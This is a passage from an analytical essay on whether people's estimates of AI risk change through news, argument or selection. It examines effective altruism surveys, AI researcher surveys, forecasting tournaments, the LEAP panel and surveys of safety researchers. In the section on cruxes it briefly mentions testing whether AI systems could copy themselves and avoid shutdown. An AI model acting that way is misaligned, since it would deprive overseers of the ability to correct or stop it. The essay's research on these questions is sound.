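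(36 − 7)² / (36 + 7) = 19.6

Values above 3.84 would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about one in 110,000.

The same test works for the other counts that Hurford and Barnett give for AI and global poverty.

| Category and cause | Moved in | Moved out | Net | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top or near-top: AI | 36 | 7 | +29 | 0.00001 |
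| Top only: AI | 24 | 13 | +11 | 0.10 |
| Top or near-top: global poverty | 9 | 17 | −8 | 0.17 |
| Top only: global poverty | 11 | 35 | −24 | 0.0005 |

AI's gains were mostly in the near-top category. The number of people who put AI in the top two categories grew by 29, but the number who called it the top priority grew by only 11, so the near-top category must have grown by 18. Global poverty lost 24 people from the top category, while its near-top category grew by 16. The typical change was therefore modest, with AI moving in people's views from a minor cause to a major one, and poverty from the top cause to one of several major ones.

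These counts are good evidence that people who stayed in the movement changed their minds about AI. The share of matched respondents giving AI a high rating rose by 15.8 percentage points. This rise is the stayers' term in the formula for splitting a change in the average, which also works for percentages.

It is much harder to say why they changed. All 184 already belonged to the movement or were close to it, and nobody asked similar people outside it the same question in 2015 and 2017. Between the two surveys, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which surprised many people who had never heard of effective altruism and may have raised their interest in AI too.

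Splitting the 184 matched respondents by the year they joined could partly substitute for a comparison with outsiders. The movement's arguments should most affect people who are new to them, so a larger shift among recent joiners would suggest socialisation. But only 43 people crossed the threshold, so the groups would be very small.

The first measurement also came late. Everyone in the panel had found the movement by 2015, some of them years earlier, so their first answers already reflected any change of mind in their first months. Two waves also cannot show whether the 36 people who raised their rating of AI still felt the same in 2019.

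### Veterans and newcomers

Hurford and Barnett also made a comparison that could use the whole 2017 sample because it needed no matching. They divided respondents into veterans, who had learned about effective altruism in 2013 or earlier, and newcomers, who had learned about it later. About half of the veterans called AI a top or near-top priority, and a smaller share of the newcomers did. Veterans were also far less likely than newcomers to give global poverty a high rating, although most of them still did. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001), and both remained when Hurford and Barnett moved the dividing line to any other year from 2011 to 2015.

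This pattern could mean that people join out of concern about poverty and later shift toward AI, or that those who joined early were always less interested in poverty. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it can't separate time in the movement from year of joining.

Hurford and Barnett checked this against the 2015 survey. If time in the movement makes people less keen on global poverty as a cause, veterans should have been less keen than newcomers in 2015 too, but they were keener. A steady effect of time in the movement can't explain why the gap reversed within two years. Hurford and Barnett suggest that the newcomers of 2017 may have been a different sort of people from those of 2015. Someone who had seen only the 2017 survey could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the sample was large, the p-value was tiny and the explanation was plausible.

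A cohort comparison can also miss a real change. On balance, the matched respondents shifted towards animal welfare between 2015 and 2017, but veterans and newcomers supported it at about the same rate in 2017. If both groups become more supportive of a cause at the same time, comparing them won't reveal the change.

Hurford and Barnett ran the 2015 check for poverty but not for AI. They concluded that more exposure to effective altruism seems to make people more inclined to support AI safety, because both the panel and the 2017 gap suggested this. The panel is the stronger evidence, since the gap could instead reflect where early members came from. The 2018 survey offers some support for that explanation. Members of the movement's own forum and of LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, were more likely to favour AI, and newer recruits were less likely to belong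 to either. Once the team allowed for memberships like these, the year someone first heard of effective altruism made little difference to how they rated AI.

That result doesn't separate selection from change of mind, because people can join a forum before or after they change their minds. A veteran who was reading LessWrong before effective altruism existed was probably already interested in AI when they joined the movement. Another who joined to fight malaria and started reading the forum three years later may have become interested in AI through the forum. Adjusting for forum membership removes the difference in both cases, including the part the movement caused.

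### Who could be matched

The 184 were a small part of the 2015 sample. Wildeford reports in *EA Survey 2018* that, of the people who identified as effective altruists and left an email address in 2015, 16% reappeared under the same address in 2017 and 15% in 2018. The rate from 2017 to 2018 was 27%. Wildeford warns that many of the missing had probably just changed their address or declined to give one, so these rates understate how many people stayed in the movement.

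For a study of belief, though, it hardly matters why someone is missing. If the 184 are the same people as Wildeford's 16%, about 1,150 people could have been matched and more than 950 were not. Among the 184, a net 29 people moved towards AI. If a net 29 of the others, only about 3%, moved away from it, the average rating of the whole group would not have moved in AI's favour. There is no particular reason to think that the others turned against AI, and many of them probably became keener too, but people who were put off by the movement's growing interest in AI are the ones one would expect to stop filling in its survey.

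People who agree to further contact differ from those who refuse. In 2020, 799 of the 2,056 respondents did not want to hear about the next survey. Rethink Priorities found that their average engagement was 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 among those who were happy to receive both that survey and others. The gap in priorities was smaller, with 46% of those who refused giving a longtermist cause their highest rating, compared with 53% of the most willing group. A panel built from willing respondents would start out somewhat too engaged and slightly too longtermist, and might become more so with each round.

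Few respondents could be matched across surveys, even as the number of rounds grew. By the 2020 analysis, Rethink Priorities could follow the average respondent across only 1.3 surveys. Since everyone appears in at least one, no more than about 31% of people can have appeared in two or more. The rest have no second answer to compare with their first.

The existing records could probably support a better test than the one from 2017. If 15% of about 1,150 people returned in 2018, roughly 170 people did, and some of them must also have answered in 2017. Three answers from the same person are enough for Kiley and Vaisey's test of whether a change lasts. The sample would be small, but the AI question has offered nearly the same five options throughout.

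In its 2020 analysis, Rethink Priorities proposed testing directly for selective exit by using linked responses to check whether people with longtermist views were more likely to answer later surveys. For unlinked data, it suggested tracking the size of groups that joined the movement in the same year by different routes. If the number of respondents who joined in 2015 through LessWrong held steady from one survey to the next while the number who joined that year through Giving What We Can fell, that would suggest that less longtermist people were leaving. This method assumes that people who stop answering the survey have left the movement, or at least that the number who stop answering is proportional to the number who leave.

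In a later comment on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention*, a member of the survey team wrote that there was now enough data across years to improve considerably on the old estimates of how many people stay in EA. No matched analysis of the AI ratings after 2017 has been found, although one may exist. Outsiders would struggle to produce one because Rethink Priorities' *Coding, data* now lists survey data from before 2021 as not publicly shareable, although the team had earlier put anonymised answers from the early rounds online and promised a linked file.

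## AI researchers asked again after three years

The 184 matched respondents in the Effective Altruism Survey had no comparison group. Researchers who build AI systems could serve as one, because they see the same news about AI as people in AI safety and most never join that field. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has asked them since 2016 how soon machines will outperform people and how badly that could turn out.

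Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team emails researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, whatever they work on. There were 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 5% median that Kestin and Soares compared with their audience's answers comes from the 2023 round. The 2024 results are overdue. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that they would come soon, but they had still not appeared in late March 2026, when the creator of a question on the prediction market Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for them.

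The survey is a repeated cross-section. In each round, respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of such machines was 2061 in the first round and 2060 in the second, but 2047 in the third.

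The outsiders' median risk estimate was the same in 2022 as in 2016, despite six years of AI news. If AI safety researchers' estimates rose over the same years, news that affects everyone equally would be a poor explanation. But a median can stay at a round number while the answers around it move. In the same period, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%.

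The respondents also changed. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many who answered in 2022 can't have been in the field in 2016. In the 2023 round, 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience may have made these researchers less worried, or they may have started out less worried than today's recruits.

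### The 49 matched researchers

One study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), did follow individuals. In 2019 the researchers wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 usable forecasts to the same person's earlier ones. They also surveyed a new sample of researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, and 289 of them gave usable forecasts.

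The year with a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the fresh sample of 2019. (The 2058 figure comes from the same 2016 answers as 2061, averaged differently.) Among the matched researchers, it moved much further, from 2062 to 2076, and their combined probability that human-level AI would arrive by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%.

Zhang and colleagues got these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combining the curves into one for the group. They found that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the matched group's two curves about one time in ten, so the 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

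The two groups also forecast different events, which makes the contrast between them less clear than it looks. The matched researchers saw the 2016 definition again, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The fresh sample forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, an easier target that people should expect sooner. If the fresh sample had answered the 2016 question, its date might have been well after 2060, and the cross-sections might not have looked stable.

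Nearly all the evidence that the matched researchers changed their minds comes from fewer than half of them. The survey has two versions of the timing question. One fixes the years and asks for probabilities, and the other fixes the probabilities and asks for years. These are the median answers from the matched group:

| Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
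| Chance within 20 years (22 people) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years (22 people) | 22% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance (27 people) | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance (27 people) | 97 | 100 |

In the first version, the medians fell by half or more (p = 0.026). If nobody had changed their mind, they should have risen slightly, since "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. In the other version, the median year for a 50% chance moved slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059 (p = 0.86). If these researchers had come to expect slower progress, both versions should have shown it. If nothing had changed, at least one of two tests would still give a p-value as low as 0.026 about 5% of the time.

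### What they said about extremely bad outcomes

Zhang and colleagues could match 68 people for the question about long-run outcomes. They did not publish this group's probabilities of an extremely bad outcome separately, but combined each person's answers into a score. The score counts an extremely good outcome as 2, a neutral one as 0 and an extremely bad one as −2, and weights each by the probability the person gave it. The group's average was 0.48 in 2016, which is slightly optimistic, and it changed by −0.006 (standard error 0.092).

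P(doom) can change even if the average change in this score is zero. Someone who moves from being sure of a neutral outcome to an even split between paradise and extinction still scores 0. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval extends down to about −0.19, and moving one percentage point of probability from neutral to extremely bad lowers the score by 0.02. The group's average probability of an extremely bad outcome could therefore have risen by nine points, with an equal fall for neutral outcomes, without the test detecting it. Among everyone who answered in 2019, that probability averaged 7%.

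Individuals' answers did move a lot, as the standard error shows. With 68 people, a standard error of 0.092 implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.76, compared with about 0.71 for people's scores in 2016. If scores varied as much in 2019, the correlation between people's 2016 and 2019 scores was only a little above 0.4. Much of this movement could be noise, since few people can divide 100% among five possible outcomes in the distant future the same way twice. Telling noise from lasting change would take a third survey of the same people, as Kiley and Vaisey's test requires.

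In the wider 2019 sample, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Researchers may have become less worried for a while, or the 2019 survey, which also covered AI governance and immigration, may have attracted different people. The matched group is too small to show which explanation is right.

### How many pairs it would take

How small a change a panel can detect depends on how much individual answers vary. If s is the standard deviation of the individual changes and n is the number of matched people, the smallest average change that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

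2.8 × s / √n.

The smallest average change that a panel of 49 people could be expected to detect is 0.4 standard deviations. If individual changes in p(doom) have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is six points, which is more than the median AI researcher's estimate of 5%. Counting only the direction of change doesn't help much. If all 49 people changed their estimates, at least 32 would have to move in the same direction for the result to be significant.

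Detecting an average change of two points would take about 440 pairs of answers from the same people. Zhang and colleagues matched 68 of 352 people on the outcomes question. At that rate, the first survey would need about 2,300 respondents, fewer than the 2023 round had. Some pairs may already exist, since the 2022 and 2023 rounds both invited authors from the same two conferences, but Grace and colleagues compare the rounds as separate samples.

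### People who had already thought about it

The 2023 survey also asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. The median probability given for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 9% among those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who answered "a little" or "very little".

Grace and colleagues are unsure how to interpret the finding that researchers who have thought more about AI's impacts are more pessimistic. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about AI's impacts because they are already worried. The link between familiarity and concern in Field's survey is ambiguous in the same way. Even if thinking caused the whole difference between 5% and 9%, it would explain only part of the gap between AI researchers and the AI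 safety field. On the log-odds scale, that difference is about a third of the one between 5% and the 25% median among AI safety leaders, who answered a differently worded question.

The same paper contains a much more striking comparison, which is probably wrong: 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another table gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The percentages also conflict with the overall result that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. For both to be right, hardly anyone who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought could have answered 10% or more. The medians of 9% and 5% are safer to use.

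### Researchers who would not take part

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were asked from the point of view of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher believes. He thought almost any answers could support alarming conclusions, and he wanted careful analysis of particular risks instead.

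Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because its questions about extinction did not say how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most requests from strangers, and suspected that the survey attracts junior people and those eager to be heard. Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist funders who worry about extinction from AI.

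In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replied to the charge of bias. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and it offered $50 to anyone who took part. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Of the rest, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit on reaching the extinction questions. This argument is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished. Only 10.3% said that the impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so roughly 10% at most work in AI safety.

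Her best evidence is that people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. The survey illustrated "very little" with "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who chose that option is unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of fear of extinction, so worried volunteers can't be what keeps the overall median at 5%. Kestin and Soares's audience shows how different the answers can be when people attend because the subject interests them.

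That addresses the concern that worried people rushed to take part. It doesn't fully address the concern that sceptics stayed away, because only 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey. Of those, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of the others would have done so, the median for everyone contacted would be just under 5%. A modest difference between the two groups could therefore change the headline figure, but only a very large one would bring the median close to zero.

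Little is known about the researchers who did not respond. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave a higher median for extinction (10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans), so the median might be higher in a more representative sample. In 2024 Grace's team asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave one, and two of them cited the harm they expected such research to cause.

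Refusals like Dietterich's could also help explain why people who have thought more about AI's impacts give higher estimates. Dietterich had presumably thought about them a good deal. If well-informed sceptics refuse to take part and well-informed worriers accept, the median among respondents who have thought a lot about AI will be too high, even if thinking about it makes nobody more worried.

A bias matters less for measuring change over time if it stays the same from round to round. This bias may have changed, because the survey has become famous and people who dislike the survey now know what to expect. Grace replies that the median was already 5% in 2016, when few people had heard of AI Impacts and the response rate was somewhat higher.

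The recontact study by Zhang and colleagues allows a direct check for selection, because everyone they wrote to had already given their views in 2016. The 68 people who answered the outcomes question again had averaged 0.48 in 2016, compared with 0.52 for all respondents that year, so they had started out about as optimistic as respondents overall.

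## Panels of forecasters and experts, 2022 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the same researchers twice, three years apart, without intervening in between. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has twice brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, had them argue for weeks or months, and recorded their estimates. Since 2025 it has also given a large panel of experts a new survey every month.

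### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests on questions that resolve within a couple of years. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats to humanity.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants in the tournament first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later stages mixed the two, and at the end each group saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise its own forecasts once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Since nobody can yet check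 a forecast about 2100, they also rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast.

When forecasting closed on 31 October, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Extinction here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar does not give the opening medians, so readers can't tell from the summary how far either number had moved. But the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

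The superforecasters are the more interesting group because many were probably new to the subject. Only 9% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts. If the case for AI risk persuaded most intelligent people who heard it, the superforecasters' median should have been well above 0.38% after a few months among those experts.

It is less clear how well the forecasters heard the case for worrying about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants blamed the format, in which they argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.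 One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he was thinking. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. However, when the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their estimates.

Karger and colleagues also suggest that some participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already thought. People who weigh evidence impartially should move towards each other after sharing it for four months, but people who look for confirmation need not, especially on questions about 2100, which won't be settled for decades. As evidence, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same people also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run. Someone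 whose friends are all worried could naturally make that mistake, but it doesn't show whether they were worried before they made those friends.

### Who finished the tournament

About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, according to a reader who commented on the institute's announcement. Together, that is about a third of all participants. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed to debate the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, which would make their estimates higher than those of experts in general. (Hadshar's text lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the text probably swaps the two headcounts.)

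Hadshar's figures give a small example of how dropout can change a median. After the tournament, the institute sent participants a further survey, which some didn't answer. To make a fair comparison, Hadshar recalculated the tournament medians for only those who answered. The superforecasters' median falls from 0.38% to 0.225% when 88 people become 78, and the AI experts' median falls from 3% to 2% when 29 become 21. Both sets of medians come from the same tournament forecasts, so neither fall reflects a change of mind.

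With so few experts, this may be chance, and the direction could differ in another panel. But on the log-odds scale, the experts' median fell by 0.42 and the superforecasters' by 0.53 only because some members were missing. A researcher who compared everyone's first answers with the remaining members' last answers could easily report a fall of that size as a change of mind.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

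The institute's next attempt involved fewer people and covered only AI. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were experts recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

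The question was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians for both ends of the project in its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*:

| | Start | End | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
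| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |

In percentage points, the gap between the groups shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimates. On the log-odds scale it shrank by about 8%, and the sceptics accounted for more than a third of the change. Most of the disagreement remained on both scales. The change is easy to overinterpret, because the median in a group of 11 is one person's answer. Groups chosen for their extreme views also tend to give milder answers when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them, because some of the extremity was chance.

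The participants also gave each other little credit for changes in their estimates. Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. So even news of a more powerful AI system can lower worried people's estimates. This news affected estimates in the study within eight weeks, and without the participants' explanations the institute might have mistaken its effect for the effect of argument.

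The institute found moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. Asked for the chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, the median sceptic said 90% and the median worried participant said 88%.

The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

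The groups disagreed more about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a wider set of terrible outcomes, including mass death and widespread misery, close to the worried group's 40%. The institute attributed much of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

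People probably develop habits of thought like these before they form an opinion about AI. If these habits influence who finds the arguments convincing, they also influence who applies to work in AI safety, which is selection. But the institute did not measure participants' outlook before they had formed a view on AI, and years of reading theoretical arguments about AI could make a person more willing to trust such arguments.

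### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Both debates ended within months, whereas the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025, is planned to run monthly surveys for three years. Its members at launch included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Members also explain their forecasts in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations.

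Most of LEAP's panel has kept responding. *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, about 82% of the number at launch, and 58 of the 60 superforecasters. Among the experts, economists had the highest response rate (60 of 68) and people from industry the lowest (57 of 76). The eighth survey ran in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both it and the first survey, about two thirds of the original number. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues could match 14% of their researchers' timing forecasts.

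The eighth survey was the first to repeat an earlier question. It asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level in each survey:

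| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so changes in who answered cannot have produced the rise. The report does not make clear whether the public's figures are also limited to repeat respondents.

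Individuals moved more than the averages suggest. About 15% of participants rose by more than one level, 11% fell by more than one level, and the other 74% stayed within one level of where they started. If those shares refer to the 264, about 40 people rose by more than a level and 29 fell by more than a level. McNemar's test, which showed a clear drift towards AI in the Effective Altruism Survey, gives 1.75 here, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance. The rise in the average could still be real, since the test excludes changes of less than a level.

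Some of the large moves are presumably noise. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's answers, and disagreement between experts for the other half. An expert that unsure can pick a different number nine months later without having learned anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same experts repeatedly may help distinguish genuine updating from noise. Kiley and Vaisey's test will need at least one more round for this question.

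The scale measures how much AI changes the world, for good or ill, so a higher answer doesn't mean a higher p(doom), either. 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

Even so, the table shows why it is risky to use outsiders to subtract the effect of news. All three groups lived through the same nine months, but their answers moved by very different amounts. Suppose a group of AI safety researchers had answered the same question and their answer had risen by 0.40. News would appear to explain the whole rise if the superforecasters were the comparison group, but more than four fifths of it would look like socialisation if the comparison group were the public.

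Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 forecasts in the 2022 tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This may be why the superforecasters' risk estimates have risen most. Few of them changed their minds in response to arguments in 2022, but some may have done so after seeing AI systems work. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them more than theory.

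### The catastrophe forecasts of 2026

LEAP turned to catastrophic risk in its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which produced the medians of 2% and 10% mentioned earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Respondents answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

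| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking about each scenario separately helps show whether people have changed their minds about how fast AI will progress or about how dangerous it would be in each scenario. Suppose someone agrees with the last column and, for simplicity, that they expect progress to be either slow or rapid. If they give rapid progress a 25% chance, their overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If a year of impressive new systems raises that 25% to 75%, their estimate doubles to 8%, even though they think AI is as dangerous in each scenario as before. A survey that asked only for the overall number would record a large change of mind about risk.

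These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2022 tournament, where the median AI expert gave 12% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100. The tournament did not specify how fast AI would progress, and its experts came from a different group that included more effective altruists. The lower figures therefore don't show that experts became less worried while AI improved enormously. LEAP can measure a change in its own members' estimates once it asks them the catastrophe question again. The institute planned to devote the tenth survey to the benefits of AI.

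### How far the results carry over to a career

The two debates are evidence against one version of the socialisation story, in which anyone who spends a few months with the arguments comes to a high estimate. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it and ended with an estimate of 0.12%.

The median estimate of the audience that Kestin and Soares polled rose from 50% to 70%, an apparent counterexample. But those people had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while the superforecasters had signed up to make forecasts. The arguments may work mainly on people who are already drawn to them. If so, selection and change of mind are hard to treat as competing explanations, because the people who join AI safety would be those its arguments move most. A panel of people who never join would then understate how much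 the field's arguments change the estimates of those who do.

Debating for eight weeks also differs from taking a job because the sceptics could go back to friends and colleagues who thought much as they did. For both sides of the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks the likelier reason is that people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but it could also be a wish to fit in. Someone who joins an AI safety organisation gains new peers, most of them worried, and either mechanism would push their estimate up. Neither debate tested this, because participants kept their existing peers.

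LEAP could in principle track job changes, since it follows people for three years and its policy group includes staff at organisations that study AI risk. Its published results group experts by profession but don't show who starts or stops working on AI safety. Even if the institute began asking, the sample would be small. If 2% of the 264 matched members moved into the field each year, there would be about five newcomers a year.

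## Surveys of AI safety researchers and the wording of the risk question

LEAP would pick up only about five new AI safety workers a year, so most evidence about the field still comes from one-off surveys of people already in it. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran one in August 2020. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran another in May 2021. The third covered people attending the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026.

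| | August 2020 | May 2021 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Bensinger | The summit's organisers |
| Respondents | 75 of 135 invited | 44 of about 117 invited | 59 attendees |
| Outcome | Extinction, or "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential | A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" |
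| Cause | AI, including misuse and war | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | Any |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% | 34% |

Bensinger also asked about the harm from humanity doing too little technical safety research, for which the median was 20% and the mean 30%.

The 2026 question does not mention AI, so someone who feared an engineered pandemic as much as AI would have included both. One respondent wrote that most of their figure came from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war. The 25% median quoted earlier for AI safety leaders is therefore an upper limit on their median for AI alone. AI probably accounts for most of that figure in a group like this, but the survey did not measure its share.

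Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different numbers. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

### A threefold gap in nine months

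The median estimate tripled between the surveys of August 2020 and May 2021, then fell from 30% to 25% over five years in which AI improved enormously. People who compared the first two surveys in 2021 looked at who had answered and what Bensinger and Clarke's team had asked them, rather than attributing the difference to news or groupthink.

An obvious possible explanation for the higher mean in Bensinger's survey is that a larger share of its respondents worked at MIRI. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five (19%) were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 (2%) in the earlier survey. Those five gave a mean estimate of 80%. Leaving them out lowers the survey's mean from 40% to 35%, still well above 23%. Another 17 respondents named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too. Leaving them out as well gives a mean of 28% and a median of 26%.

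The remaining five-point gap between the means could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation was 24 points, as in 2026, the standard error of the difference between the means of groups of 22 and 75 people would be about six points. But the medians still differ, at 26% and 10%, and it is hard to justify excluding all 17 people who did not name their employer.

Both surveys sent invitations to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Bensinger also invited people at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Clarke and his colleagues added eight other organisations, several of them small or concerned with other risks besides AI, and some independent researchers. The 2026 list differed from both, and one critic guessed that the people on it represented about 30% of the thinking in the field.

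The 2020 survey defined the risk more broadly, which should have raised its estimates. Clarke and his colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, including wars and deliberate misuse. Bensinger's question covered only AI systems that failed to do what their deployers intended. If "catastrophe" meant the same thing in both surveys, the 2020 question covered every case that Bensinger's did, yet it got the lower median.

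Bensinger did not tell his respondents how much of the future's value would have to be lost, so their answers may not have meant the same thing. He explained afterwards that he would count the loss of a tenth of that value as an existential catastrophe, while others reserve the term for losing most of it. One respondent said they had tried to find a middle point between a great future that could have been far better and a future in which humanity destroys itself.

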